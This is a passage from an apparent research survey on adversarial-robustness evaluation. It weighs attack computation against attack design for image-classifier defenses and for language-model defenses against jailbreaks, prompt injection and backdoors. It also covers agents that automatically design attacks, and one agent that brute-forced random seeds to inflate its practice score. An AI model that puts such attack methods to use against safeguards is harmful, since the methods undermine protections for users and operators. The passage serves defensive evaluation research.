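Running the attack for more than 250 steps made no further difference. Tramèr and colleagues then switched to the Brendel and Bethge attack, which starts from a badly distorted image that the network already misclassifies and moves along the boundary between right and wrong answers towards the original image. Twenty steps of this attack reduced accuracy to 5%, and repeating it a few times on the remaining images reduced accuracy to 0%.

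The larger steps removed 22 points without any extra gradients, using 75 times as many gradients removed another 19, and the different attack removed the last seven. But this division depends on the order of the changes. Ten steps of ε/10 can move a pixel by at most ε, half the width of its permitted range. Thirty steps of that size could have moved it as far as ten of the larger ones. If Tramèr and colleagues had added steps first, they might have attributed much of the gain from larger steps to computation.

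### Changing what the attack optimises

The ensemble was one of 13 defenses from major conferences that Tramèr and colleagues broke in the same paper. Most of the designers had already tried attacks adapted to their own defense. Tramèr and colleagues classified 12 of the 13 new attacks as changing what was optimised, for example by using a new loss, focusing on the defense's weakest component or including a step that earlier attacks had skipped. The remaining attack, on the ensemble, needed only better settings and a different search method.

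One of the 12 defenses used many networks whose yes-or-no answers together form a code word for each class. Its code applied a chain of operations that nearly cancel out mathematically but make the gradient numerically unstable. Tramèr and colleagues removed these operations and changed the loss, which reduced accuracy under attack from the published 57% to below 20%. They then ran the attack toward each of the nine wrong labels from five starting points, and accuracy fell below 5%. The changes to the attack therefore lowered accuracy by more than 37 percentage points, while the extra runs lowered it by less than 20.

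Extra steps can even work against an attacker who uses the wrong loss. Another of the defenses adds random noise to each image and flags the image if the logits change in a suspicious way. PGD tends to produce images that the network misclassifies with unusually high confidence, because its loss rewards this, and that is the sign the detector is designed to catch. The designers reported detecting 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each image until its logits matched those of an ordinary image from another class. The simpler version of the detector then caught 17% of attacks. When they also averaged over the random noise, it caught none.

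In one case, the new attack needed both a better design and a lot of computation. The k-Winners-Take-All defense keeps only the largest outputs in each layer of a network and sets the others to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which outputs survive, so the loss jumps between plateaus, and the gradient at a point can't be used to predict the next jump. When Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD for 400 steps instead of the designers' 40, the attack seemed to find errors only by chance. They then averaged 20,000 gradients from random nearby points before each step. After 100 such steps, an adversarially trained network with this defense had 0.16% accuracy, while its designers had claimed 50.0%.

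That attack takes two million gradients per image, or about three minutes at the speed given earlier for a network of this type. A threat model with a limit of 10,000 gradients would exclude it. But when Croce and Hein used Square Attack on another network with the same defense, 5,000 queries, which take about as much computation as 2,000 gradients, reduced accuracy from a published 52.4% to 20.4%. Two million gradients is therefore a poor estimate of the computation needed to cause most of the loss in accuracy.

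### Language models

Nasr and colleagues found a similar pattern in 12 defenses for language models, though their experiments separate the effects of more computation and a better attack less well. Some of these defenses are meant to stop harmful requests, and others are meant to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file that the model reads for someone else. The designers had mostly tested them on fixed lists of known attacks or with general-purpose search methods that used little computation, and most had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defense and ran them with far more computation. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defenses.

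Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, is a typical example. Attacks from a fixed benchmark succeeded 2% of the time, while a search that revised its attempts in response to the model's behaviour succeeded 96% of the time. The search used more computation as well as feedback, so we can't tell from these two figures alone how much each contributed.

A comparison on another defense, MELON, comes closer to isolating the effect of the attack's design. MELON runs the model a second time without the user's request and looks for actions that appear in both runs. The search attack succeeded 76% of the time without any information about the defense, and 95% of the time when the language model that proposed new attempts was given information about how MELON worked. The gain came from this information rather than from a new search method.

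People also did better than the automated search. Nasr and colleagues held a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of cases, the participants together succeeded in every case, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison is uneven because it sets a large group against one program. People need very little computing power to write an attack, so a limit on computation would hardly affect them.

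### Agents that design attacks

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because each defense needs its own analysis. If so, a limit on computation would not restrict the attacker's main resource, expert attention. AI agents have since begun to do this analysis, so an attacker can now use computation to design an attack as well as to run it.

Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested how well agents break defenses for image classifiers. Their best combination of agents broke 87% of defenses rewritten as teaching exercises but only 37% of those in researchers' original code. The strongest single model they name, Claude Opus 4, broke 30% of the defenses in original code. These scores are from mid-2025, and later models are much better at programming, so agents can now do at least this well.

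An earlier version of the benchmark paper, by Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), shows where the agents got stuck. It divides the work into four stages and reports how many of the 51 defenses in original code the best agent took through each stage.

| Stage | Defenses |
|---|---|
| Run the defended network correctly | 31 |
| Get gradients through the whole defense | 22 |
| Carry out a one-step attack | 13 |
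| Carry out a many-step attack | 11 |

Most failures came before the agent had run any attack steps. Once a one-step attack worked, the many-step version usually did too. More attack steps would not have helped with the 29 defenses for which the agent never obtained gradients, but more computation for the agent itself might have, since it could have spent longer on the code. Running the agents cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defense, depending on the model.

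*Claudini* (2026) held the computation of each attack fixed while an agent changed the design. It gave Claude Opus 4.6 a library of more than 30 published attacks on language models and asked it to invent better ones. The agent repeatedly wrote a new algorithm, tested it and studied the result. One target was a 20-billion-parameter model that screens messages for harmful content. Every attack had $3\times10^{17}$ operations, about two hours on the GPU assumed earlier. The best published method got 47.5% of a set of new harmful requests past the screen, while the best algorithms from two separate runs of the agent got 75% and 80% past it. Better design therefore raised the success rate by about 30 percentage points.

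The fixed budget excludes the computation spent searching for the attack's design, but that search was short. Each run tried about 100 algorithms and tested them on a single request, with up to $10^{15}$ operations each. If every test used its full allowance, the tests in one run took about $10^{17}$ operations, or about a third of the budget for one full attack, not counting the computation needed to run the agent.

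Another experiment in *Claudini* compared the agent with an automated tuning program on the task of making small language models output random text. The program tried 100 settings for each of 25 published attacks, and the agent's sixth algorithm beat the best of these 2,500 combinations. Most of the agent's progress came from combining parts of published attacks and adjusting their settings, and it did far worse when it started with only one published attack. Human researchers had therefore already supplied much of the design.

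The agent also tried brute force instead of designing a better attack. Late in one run against the screening model, it searched random seeds and started new attacks from the best earlier result. This greatly improved its score on the practice request but did not help on new requests.

An attacker can reuse an attack algorithm on new targets. Algorithms that the agent had developed on three small models also worked on the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta SecAlign. The best of them succeeded every time, while the best tuned published method succeeded 82% of the time. Because the search for an algorithm doesn't have to be repeated for each target, a limit on computation per attack doesn't account for the computation used in that search.

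Designers can use the same tools to test their own defenses. *APEX* (2026), which proposes a defense for AI agents, tests each defense with a language model that rewrites attacks based on that defense's responses. *Claudini* recommends a search by agents as the minimum test for any new defense. Such a test finds more weaknesses than a fixed attack does, but a defense that passes may still fail when a better model repeats the search.

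### Telling the two causes apart

An evaluator can separate computation from design by running both the old and the new attack on both the old and the new budget. Suppose the results are these:

| | 100 gradients | 900 gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Old attack | 60% | 57% |
| New attack | 42% | 37% |

The new design lowers accuracy by 18 points on the small budget and 20 on the large one, while the extra computation lowers it by 3 to 5, so the design accounts for most of the drop whichever change the evaluator makes first. If the old attack had instead lowered accuracy to 38% with 900 gradients, the new attack would mainly have saved computation.

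For feature scattering, the missing runs are cross-entropy with 900 steps and targeted DLR with 100. For the ResNet-20 ensemble, the missing run is the original step size with 250 steps. Each would take under a second per image on a modern GPU. With k-Winners-Take-All, either change alone might have little effect and both together a large one, in which case the effect couldn't be meaningfully divided between the two causes.

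The comparison is fair only if both attacks have the same number of passes through the network, as in AttackBench, and the old attack isn't wasting its larger budget by cycling through the same few points. Both attacks also need equally careful tuning. *Claudini* found that tuning alone improved published attacks substantially, so a new attack can look better than an old one only because its inventors spent longer tuning it. Evaluators could show this by reporting how many versions of each attack they tried and how much computation the trials took.

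## Whether costlier defenses make attacks disproportionately costly

Some designers deliberately slow attackers down by making the model take longer to run. Their defenses may clean each image before classifying it, run the network many times and average the answers, or, like Counter-Attack, attack every incoming image. An attacker who targets the whole system has to repeat this extra work at every step of the attack. Such a defense justifies a limit on the attacker's computation only if it increases the attacker's computation faster than the defender's, as a longer key does for a cipher.

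### Two costs that rise together

Suppose one run of the undefended model takes one unit of computation and the defense multiplies this by $k$. An attack takes $T$ steps and averages $m$ gradients at each step. Counting a gradient as one run of the system, which understates it by a factor of two or three, the costs per image are

$$C_{\text{defender}}=k,\qquad C_{\text{attacker}}\approx kmT,\qquad \frac{C_{\text{attacker}}}{C_{\text{defender}}}\approx mT.$$

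The factor $k$ cancels, so an attack with 1,000 steps and one gradient per step takes about 1,000 times as much computation as classifying the image, whether $k$ is 1 or 100. With a cipher, by contrast, a longer key enormously raises the ratio of the attacker's computation to the defender's.

The attacker still needs more computation in absolute terms. With $k=100$, a 1,000-step attack on WRN-28-10 would take 80 seconds of GPU time instead of 0.8. But the defender has to run the slower system on every image, including the harmless ones, so classifying a million images would take about seven hours instead of four minutes. By the formula above, the defender uses more computation than all the attackers together if fewer than one image in 1,000 is an attack.

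A defense can raise the ratio of attacker to defender computation by forcing the attacker to use more steps or more gradients per step. The attacker can lower it by avoiding the slow part of the defense. If adversarial examples computed on the undefended model also fool the defended one, each gradient takes one unit of computation instead of $k$. The ratio then falls to $mT/k$, and slowing the defense further increases only the defender's computation.

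### Nine defenses that adapt to each input

In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) attacked nine defenses that adjust either the image or the network for each input by running a small computation, usually an optimisation. The table compares each defense's accuracy with that of the same network without it. All results are for CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, except closed-loop control, which uses 2/255.

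| Defense | Inference cost | Claimed accuracy | Measured accuracy | Network alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | 2× | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| ATLD+ | 4× | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Anti-adversary | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| AID-purifier | 40× | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| HD | 46× | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Closed-loop control | 59× | 50% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| ADP | 176× | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
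| Contrastive purification | 407× | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| SOAP | 518× | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |

Five of the defenses (SODEF, Anti-adversary, AID-purifier, HD and contrastive purification) start from a network that is already robust. None improved on that network, and four made it slightly worse. The other four start from networks with little or no robustness. Three gained about four to six percentage points. The fourth, ADP, gained 33.7 points, but ordinary adversarial training does better without slowing the network down.

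Several of the breaks used shortcuts. To attack SODEF, Croce and colleagues ran PGD on the plain network, with five runs of 100 steps, and tried the results on the defended one. The defense therefore added no computation to those 500 gradients. SODEF's designers had also transferred attacks from the plain network, but they used AutoAttack, which returns the unaltered image whenever it fails, so most of the images they transferred were unaltered. Keeping the altered images instead lowered accuracy from 60.9% to 52.2%.

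Anti-adversary changes each image to make the network more confident in its original prediction. This flattens the loss and misleads attacks that use gradients or scores, but it rarely changes the predicted label. An attack that uses only predicted labels reduced accuracy to 66.6% with 10,000 queries, with or without the defense.

A partial shortcut reduced the computation needed to attack HD. HD runs 20 optimisation steps on each image, which takes 41 forward and backward passes. The attack used 250 steps with four gradients each, or 1,000 gradients, which would have taken about 42,000 passes to compute through the full defense. Croce and colleagues instead built the attack using a version of HD with only five optimisation steps, then tested the results on the full version. Building the attack this way took about 12,000 passes, which lowered the ratio of attack to defense computation from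 roughly 1,000 to 290.

A slow defense can be practical to attack even without a shortcut. SOAP takes 518 times as long to run as its network alone, and a 1,000-step attack on it reduced accuracy to 3.7%. At the speed given earlier for a ResNet-18, the type of network SOAP uses, that attack would take roughly a minute per image.

AID-purifier did help on one dataset, SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, where it raised accuracy under attack from 10.5% to 29.1%. A longer attack, with 1,000 steps and ten restarts, lowered this to 25.0%. Croce and colleagues note that standard adversarial training can exceed 40%.

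They suggest that the slowness of such defenses could become a strength if adding computation to the defense forced the attacker to add even more. Their experiments can't show whether this happens, because they measured each defense at only one setting.

A defense can also act at test time without slowing the model. In *Robust Feature Inference*, Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2023) adjust the weights of a trained network's last layer once, keeping only the features they estimate to be most robust. They report consistent gains in robustness. Inference takes as long as before, so $k$ stays at 1 and the gains can't come from making each gradient require more computation.

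### Why random choices are not like keys

ADP adds random noise to an image before cleaning it, and other defenses randomly crop, resize or otherwise alter images. A defense that draws 100 random bits for each image has $2^{100}$ possible versions, as many as a 100-bit cipher has keys. The attacker doesn't know which version the system will use, so it might seem that an attack has to search all of them.

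But the attacker doesn't need to find the right version, only a change to the image that fools most versions. To choose the next step, the attacker estimates the average gradient over all versions from a random sample of $m$. If a pixel's slope varies between versions with standard deviation σ, the error of the estimate is about

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt m}.$$

The number of versions doesn't appear in this formula. Similarly, an opinion poll of 1,000 randomly chosen people is about as accurate for a country of a billion as for one of ten million.

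Suppose the gradient for a pixel varies randomly, following a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 10. A single gradient then has the correct sign 54% of the time, an average of 100 gradients 84% and an average of 400 gradients 98%. PGD uses only the sign, and errors in one step partly cancel those in another.

If the designer doubles σ, the attacker needs four times as many gradients for the same accuracy. Randomness can therefore raise the ratio $mT$, but the increase is quadratic in the noise, not exponential. Noise strong enough to make the gradients unreliable also tends to make the classifier less accurate. ADP compensates by averaging the outputs from ten noisy copies of each image, which increases the defender's computation and also makes the output steadier for the attacker.

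Croce and colleagues attacked ADP with ten steps of 200 gradients each. ADP is 176 times as slow as the plain network, so these 2,000 gradients take as long as about 350,000 plain ones. ADP's classifier is a WRN-28-10, so at the speed assumed earlier the attack takes about four and a half minutes per image. The attack halved the claimed accuracy, and the true accuracy may well be lower still, because ten steps is a short attack.

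They measured the effect of randomness more directly on contrastive purification. Accuracy was 58.4% with random choices and 16 gradients per step, and 56.4% when they fixed the random choices in advance. Randomness therefore raised accuracy against this attack by about two percentage points, although the attacker had to compute 16 times as many gradients.

The comparison with keys fails because a wrong key, even one that is nearly right, reveals nothing useful about a message. But two random versions of a classifier usually share the same weights, so a change that fools one is likely to fool the other. If the versions had nothing in common, their gradients would cancel out and averaging them would be useless to an attacker. Shi, Hsu and Bishop use secret codes to try to achieve something like this, but they had to assume that no permitted change flips too many of the random classifiers at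 once.

### Why a public leaderboard excluded slow defenses

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public ranking of defenses for image classifiers, tested mainly with AutoAttack. It excluded models whose gradients are generally zero, models that make random choices when classifying an image, and models that run an optimisation loop for each input.

With an optimisation loop, computing a gradient through the whole system is very difficult or takes an enormous amount of computation, so evaluators usually need a new loss designed for that defense. Randomness makes gradient estimates noisy. It also changes what robust accuracy means, because the same image can get the right label on one run and the wrong label on the next. For all three kinds, no standard attack had worked reliably across defenses, and a ranking based on AutoAttack alone would have rewarded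 models that merely made the attack fail.

The rule concerned what a standard test could measure. The organisers did not claim that such defenses can never work. They noted that randomness can help designers obtain certificates, acknowledged that the exclusions might bias the ranking, and promised to lift them if reliable tests became available.

Slow defenses also widen the gap between the computing time an evaluator needs and the time an attacker needs. Attacking ADP on 1,000 test images would take about three days of GPU time. That can discourage evaluators without deterring an attacker who wants to fool the defense on a single image.

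### Cleaning images with diffusion models

A diffusion model generates images by starting from noise and removing a little of it at a time. DiffPure, a defense from 2022, adds enough noise to an incoming image to drown out an attacker's changes, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise in about 100 steps and passes the result to an ordinary classifier.

Computing a gradient through 100 steps in the usual way takes a lot of memory, so DiffPure's designers used the adjoint method, which works back through the cleaning process with a fixed amount of memory. Yeh, Yu and Lu (2025), in *Test-Time Adversarial Defense with Opposite Adversarial Path and High Attack Time Cost*, found that the designers' test had applied the method once to the whole process. When they applied it separately at each step, DiffPure's accuracy fell from 76.6% to 64.1% on 64 CIFAR-10 images, and from 46.9% to 28.1%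 on ImageNet. An attack from 2023 reduced DiffPure's CIFAR-10 accuracy to 46.9%.

Yeh and colleagues then proposed their own defense and presented the long time needed to attack it as an advantage. They train a purifier to change an attacked image so that the classifier's loss for the correct label is lower than on the original image. The purifier then guides each step of the diffusion model. A stronger version runs two linked diffusion processes, which they call paths, so that an attacker has to compute gradients through both.

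The next table gives accuracy and attack time per image on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. All three attacks are adaptive. The first skips the cleaning process when computing gradients, and the first two average over randomness. DiffAttack is designed for diffusion-based defenses.

| Attack | DiffPure: accuracy | Attack time | Two paths: accuracy | Attack time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate gradients (BPDA+EOT) | 80.9% | 10 minutes | 81.3% | 1.9 hours |
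| PGD+EOT | 46.9% | 1 hour | 53.1% | 6.3 hours |
| DiffAttack | 46.9% | not given | 93.8% | 5.7 hours |

The first two attacks took about 12 and 6 times as long against the two-path defense as against DiffPure. In a separate timing on four images, cleaning took 35 seconds with DiffPure and 73 seconds with the two-path defense, while the attack took 2,509 and 7,517 seconds. The ratio of attack time to defense time therefore rose from 71 to 103.

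That rise is weak evidence of a growing advantage. The 73 seconds has a margin of 34 seconds either way, wide enough to account for the whole increase in the ratio. The designers' own analysis also predicts that a second path doubles both sides' costs and leaves the ratio unchanged. According to that analysis, the ratio depends on the number of diffusion steps $S$ and the number of gradients averaged, $m$:

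$$\frac{C_{\text{attacker}}}{C_{\text{defender}}}\approx m\log_2 S.$$

With 100 diffusion steps and 20 gradients, the formula gives a ratio of 133. It omits the number of attack steps, which would multiply the result. The logarithm comes from the adjoint method, which takes more computation per step as the process gets longer. This favours the defender, but the ratio grows very slowly. Increasing the diffusion steps from 100 to 10,000 would make the defense 100 times slower and only double the ratio.

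The attack times are also upper bounds. The 2023 attack was designed to compute its gradients on a shortened diffusion process, much like the shortcut against HD, but Yeh and colleagues used the full number of steps. If a process one-fifth as long gave nearly as good gradients, the attack would take a little over one hour instead of 6.3.

The 93.8% accuracy under DiffAttack is weak evidence of robustness because, as Yeh and colleagues point out, that attack follows only one of the two paths. PGD+EOT broke almost half the images. The defense's lead over DiffPure under PGD+EOT is also small. The percentages fit a sample of 32 or 64 images, which would make the difference two or four images. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that approximate gradients may have made their defense look more robust than it is. A better test would combine an attack on both paths with shortened versions of the defense.

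At two dollars per GPU hour, the 6.3-hour attack costs about $13. That would stop the spammer but not the person with the forged $1,000 cheque, who would succeed about half the time. The defender needs at least 18 seconds to clean each image, which costs about one cent. An operator who checks a million images a day would pay $10,000 a day.

### Longer reasoning in language models

Reasoning models are language models that work through a problem in writing before they answer. They can reason for longer on harder problems, which gives the operator a simple way to use more computation on each request. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether this extra computation makes the models harder to attack, using o1-preview and o1-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024. They did not train the models against the attacks or give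 them information about the attacks in advance.

Zaremba and colleagues varied both the attacker's effort and the length of the model's reasoning. Depending on the attack, they measured effort by the length of the prompt or by the number of attempts, optimisation steps or hidden instructions. In one set of tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore any text between two markers. The attacker wrote that text and tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. In another set, the model looked up facts on a web page where the attacker had hidden instructions to output the word "COMPROMISED".

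On these tasks, longer reasoning generally made attacks less successful, and in many cases their success rate fell towards zero. Sometimes the success rate rose at first, probably because a model needs a minimum amount of computation to follow the attacker's instructions.

Longer reasoning could be an exception to the constant ratio between the attacker's computation and the defender's. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the attacker needs $1/p$ attempts on average. Each attempt makes the model reason for $k$ units, so the attack takes $k/p$ units on average, which is $1/p$ times the computation for one answer. If doubling the reasoning cuts $p$ tenfold, this ratio rises tenfold. But when the model is on someone else's server, the operator runs every attempt and the attacker pays only what the service charges.

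The experiments don't show how fast $p$ falls once it is small. One of the attacks, in which another language model proposes the attempts, stopped after 25, too few to tell a 0.1% chance of success per attempt from zero. The plots measure the attacker's effort in different units for different attacks, so they can't be used to compare the growth in that effort with the growth in the model's computation.

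Longer reasoning helped much less when the rules were unclear. An attacker requesting harmful information could often find a wording for which answering was not clearly a violation, and more reasoning doesn't help a model apply a rule that has such a loophole. Zaremba and colleagues also devised an attack that tries to make the model think less, which would undo the defense by lowering $k$.

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that longer reasoning can make smaller open models more robust when attackers can't see the reasoning, but found that it consistently made them less robust when attackers could. One likely reason is that longer reasoning has more places where harmful content can appear, even if the final answer is a refusal. Hiding the reasoning doesn't fully solve the problem, since attackers may be able to extract it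 or exploit the tools a model uses while reasoning.

### Attacks on images shown to language models

Reasoning did little against altered images in tests by Zaremba and colleagues. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attacks' success rate fell from 46% at first to 39% at the highest level of reasoning. McDonald and colleagues suggest that extra computation helps only if the model is already robust enough to follow instructions when its input has been altered.

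McDonald and colleagues tested this on three models that answer questions about images. In a typical case, the image showed a football and the attacker used PGD to make the model call it a cube. The prompt instructed the model to trust the accompanying text over the image, and the text described a round football lying in the grass. To increase the computation, they repeated that text. The table gives the number of PGD steps before the attack succeeded, averaged over four images with three questions about each.

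| Model's adversarial training | Budget | No text | Text once | Three times | Five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64/255 | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| Light | 64/255 | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.3 | 9.2 |
| Light | 16/255 | 18.8 | 24.7 | 26.5 | 27.2 |
| Heavy | 64/255 | 25.4 | 50.8 | 57.5 | 63.2 |

For the most robust model, the number of steps rose two and a half times, while a few repeated sentences added little to the length of the input, so $T$ grew much faster than $k$. But most of the increase came from including the text once, and the text contains the correct answer, which a real operator wouldn't have. Repeating it four more times added only 12 steps, and the margins of error are eight to ten steps.

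The budget of 64/255 is also eight times the usual one for CIFAR-10. At that size, the attack could succeed by making the ball look like a cube. "Cube" was then arguably a reasonable answer, and the attack took longer partly because it had to redraw the picture. At 16/255, no attack on this model succeeded within the 100-step limit, even without the text, so the experiment can't show whether the text helped.

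A second experiment used images altered in advance using other models. Asking the most robust model to reason step by step raised its accuracy on these images from 62% to 73%, but its accuracy on the unaltered versions rose almost as much, from 62% to 72.5%. The attack had no visible effect on this model even without step-by-step reasoning, so the gain reflects better image recognition and not an increase in the computation an attacker needs.

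### Attack and training costs across model sizes

A defender can also use the extra computation once, on adversarial training, instead of on every input. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) compares the attacker's computation with the defender's. The researchers trained language models of many sizes to classify text, for example as spam or not spam, and then trained them further on attacked examples. The attacker used Greedy Coordinate Gradient or one of two other methods to choose a short string of tokens to add to each text.

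For the spam task, they plotted the computation an attacker needs to reach a 2% success rate against the computation spent on adversarial training, with both on logarithmic scales. The slope $s$ of such a plot means that

$$C_{\text{attacker}}\propto C_{\text{defender}}^{\,s}.$$

If the slope is 1, doubling the defender's computation forces the attacker to double theirs, but if it is 0.5, the attacker needs only 41% more. Howe and colleagues found a slope below 1 for every model size they studied, so the attacker could offset an increase in the defender's computation with a smaller percentage increase in their own.

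The attacker's advantage shrank as the models grew, and Howe and colleagues extrapolate that sufficiently large models might eventually favour the defender. The defender also has an advantage that the slope doesn't capture, because adversarial training is done once, while this attacker has to search again for each text.

In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) used the same data to study how the defender's costs grow with model size. Canale registered the method and decision rule before looking at the results, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards. The target was to reduce the success rate of a 128-step attack on the spam classifiers to 10% or less.

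The computation needed for this grew as $N^{0.60}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. The largest model was about 340 times the size of the smallest but needed only about 33 times as much computation for adversarial training, which fell from about 0.3% to 0.03% of the computation for the original training. The estimated exponents for three other tasks were between 0.35 and 0.49, though the last of these was too uncertain to classify.

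This is good news for defenders who are building larger models anyway, but it doesn't show that attacks need disproportionately more computation. The attack always had 128 steps, and each step took more computation on a larger model only because the model takes more to run. The defender's computation grows by the same factor $k$. A longer attack might have broken the larger models easily.

The exponent may also be too low. The smaller models trained for up to 60 rounds against attacks that strengthened slowly, while the largest trained for five. This difference probably inflated the smaller models' costs. Among the four smallest models, which trained for the same number of rounds, the estimated exponent was 0.25, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87.

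How much training a defense needs also depends on whether the defender knows what the attacker will do. No model of any size reached the target when trained against random strings of tokens instead of Greedy Coordinate Gradient. Canale found a similar difference in a separate experiment with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret phrase triggers. When the defender knew the phrase, 128 to 256 training examples removed the backdoor from models of every size. When the defender didn't know the phrase, 4,096 examples failed to remove the backdoor from four of the five models.

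### Measuring a growing advantage

The slope that Howe and colleagues used for adversarial training would also work for defenses that use more computation on each input. A slope of 1 means the ratio between the two sides' computation stays constant, and a slope above 1 means the defender's advantage grows. The best candidate for a slope above 1 is longer reasoning on tasks with clear rules, where Zaremba and colleagues saw many attacks fail almost completely. The result for the most robust model in the football experiment points the same way but is much weaker. None of the nine test-time defenses has shown a slope above 1, and neither has the two-path diffusion defense.

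An experiment on reasoning models could settle the question for a given task. Researchers would set the reasoning length to 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64 times a base level, and at each setting find the least computation with which any attack reaches, say, a 50% success rate. Risk-compute curves already show this minimum for models at a single setting. If the slope on a log-log plot of attacker computation against reasoning length were 1, the attacker's computation would rise 64-fold from the lowest setting to the highest, compared with 512-fold if the slope were 1.5.

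The attacks would have to include shortcuts, such as developing a prompt against the model at its shortest reasoning setting and then using it at the longest. They would also need enough attempts to measure small success rates. The same design would work for diffusion defenses, with the number of paths or cleaning steps replacing reasoning length. As with any measured work factor, a better attack could still lower the slope.

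## How to tell when an attack has run long enough

An evaluator who puts no limit on the attacker still has to stop the test at some point. Certificates and exact solvers are rarely practical for larger networks, so evaluators rely on stopping rules, any of which can fail.

### Plotting and doubling

Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the attack's success against the number of steps, at least for a few images. The curve should eventually level off. If it is still rising, the attack needs more steps. They then suggest doubling the number of steps and checking that the success rate doesn't rise.

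An attack needs more steps when the perturbation budget is larger or the steps are smaller. With a budget of 8/255, a pixel takes 16 steps of 1/255 to cross its permitted range, or 160 steps if each is a tenth as long. At that budget, Carlini and colleagues expect white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet to level off within 100 or 1,000 steps, while black-box attacks may need over 100,000 queries.

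Some models need far more steps. Carlini and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Qian and Wegman in which gradient descent took a million steps. At the speed assumed earlier for WRN-28-10, that would take 13 minutes per image, or 90 days for the full CIFAR-10 test set. An evaluator could still run such an attack on a few dozen images to check whether the shorter attack had levelled off.

The doubling test can miss slow progress. Suppose each doubling of the step count breaks another 0.3% of images. Accuracy then seems unchanged between 1,000 and 2,000 steps, but ten doublings, from 1,000 steps to about a million, lower it by three percentage points.

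### Restarts behind a flat curve

Accuracy can also level off as steps increase even though restarts would still find many errors. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, adversarially trained a WRN-28-10 on small ImageNet images and then briefly on CIFAR-10. The model kept 57.4% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD and 57.2% under 100, so it passed the doubling test. Marius Mosbach, who led the study that broke logit pairing, then attacked 1,000 of the test images with 100 steps from each of 1,000 random starts, and accuracy fell to 52.9%.

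The choice of images may account for some of that drop, since a sample of 1,000 has a standard error of about 1.5 points. But Croce and Hein measured 54.9% on the full test set with AutoAttack, so the 57.2% was at least 2.3 points too high. AutoAttack used about 1,900 gradients and 5,000 further queries per surviving image, compared with 100,000 gradients for the restarts. Under both attacks, the network was still more robust than earlier adversarially trained networks.

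Doubling the number of restarts is a weak test too. Suppose an attack can break 500 of 10,000 test images, but only from one start in 1,000. Ten starts break about five of these images, and ten more break another five. The evaluator sees accuracy fall by 0.05 percentage points and stops, with about 490 vulnerable images still counted as robust.

A failed set of restarts does limit how easy the remaining errors are to reach. If $k$ independent starts all fail on an image, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the chance of success per start is below

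$$1-0.05^{1/k}.$$

The limit is 26% for ten starts, the number that Carlini and colleagues say has worked well in earlier studies. It falls to 0.3% for 1,000 starts, but no number of starts brings it to zero.

### When PGD repeats itself

Extra steps achieve nothing if the attack is cycling through the same points, as in the toy case where the pixel alternated between −0.5 and −0.4. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) found in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* that this happens often on real networks, but only at the edge of the perturbation budget.

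Suppose PGD attacks an image of two pixels with a budget of 8 and a step size of 2. Each step pushes the first pixel past its limit, and the projection returns it to 8. The loss is highest when the second pixel is at 3, but PGD moves that pixel back and forth between 2 and 4. It never settles on 3 because its steps are too long and never shrink.

Ordinary PGD chooses its next point from the current point alone, so if it returns to a point it has already visited, it will repeat the same steps. None of the points on that loop fooled the model, so continuing the attack won't either. Doldo and colleagues therefore store a short numerical fingerprint of each point and stop the attack when a fingerprint recurs.

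Tests of the method covered 12 adversarially robust networks for ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes), with a limit of 1,000 steps per image. Measured accuracy was the same as with full-length PGD. The method saved about 90% or more of the steps on eight networks, 42% and 46% on two, and less than 2% on the other two.

On the eight networks with the largest savings, PGD returned to an earlier point after 33 to 88 steps for the median image that withstood the attack. Running PGD for 1,000 steps on such a network therefore tests fewer than 90 different points around a typical surviving image. The doubling test would show no change, but only because the second 1,000 steps would revisit points already tested.

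The proof covers one run, with one loss and one starting point. It also requires a deterministic model and an attack with a fixed step size and no momentum, so it doesn't apply to Auto-PGD. PGD's accuracy figures were within 3 points of those from a larger attack ensemble on CIFAR-10 and within 7 on CIFAR-100, so a run that has provably finished may still miss many errors.

Doldo and colleagues also tried restarting PGD from a new random point whenever it returned to a point it had already visited, with 500 steps in total. This lowered accuracy on the seven CIFAR networks by at most a third of a percentage point. But on the networks where PGD repeats soonest, 500 steps allow only about 12 to 15 runs, far fewer than the 1,000 that Mosbach used.

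### Stopping at a fixed budget

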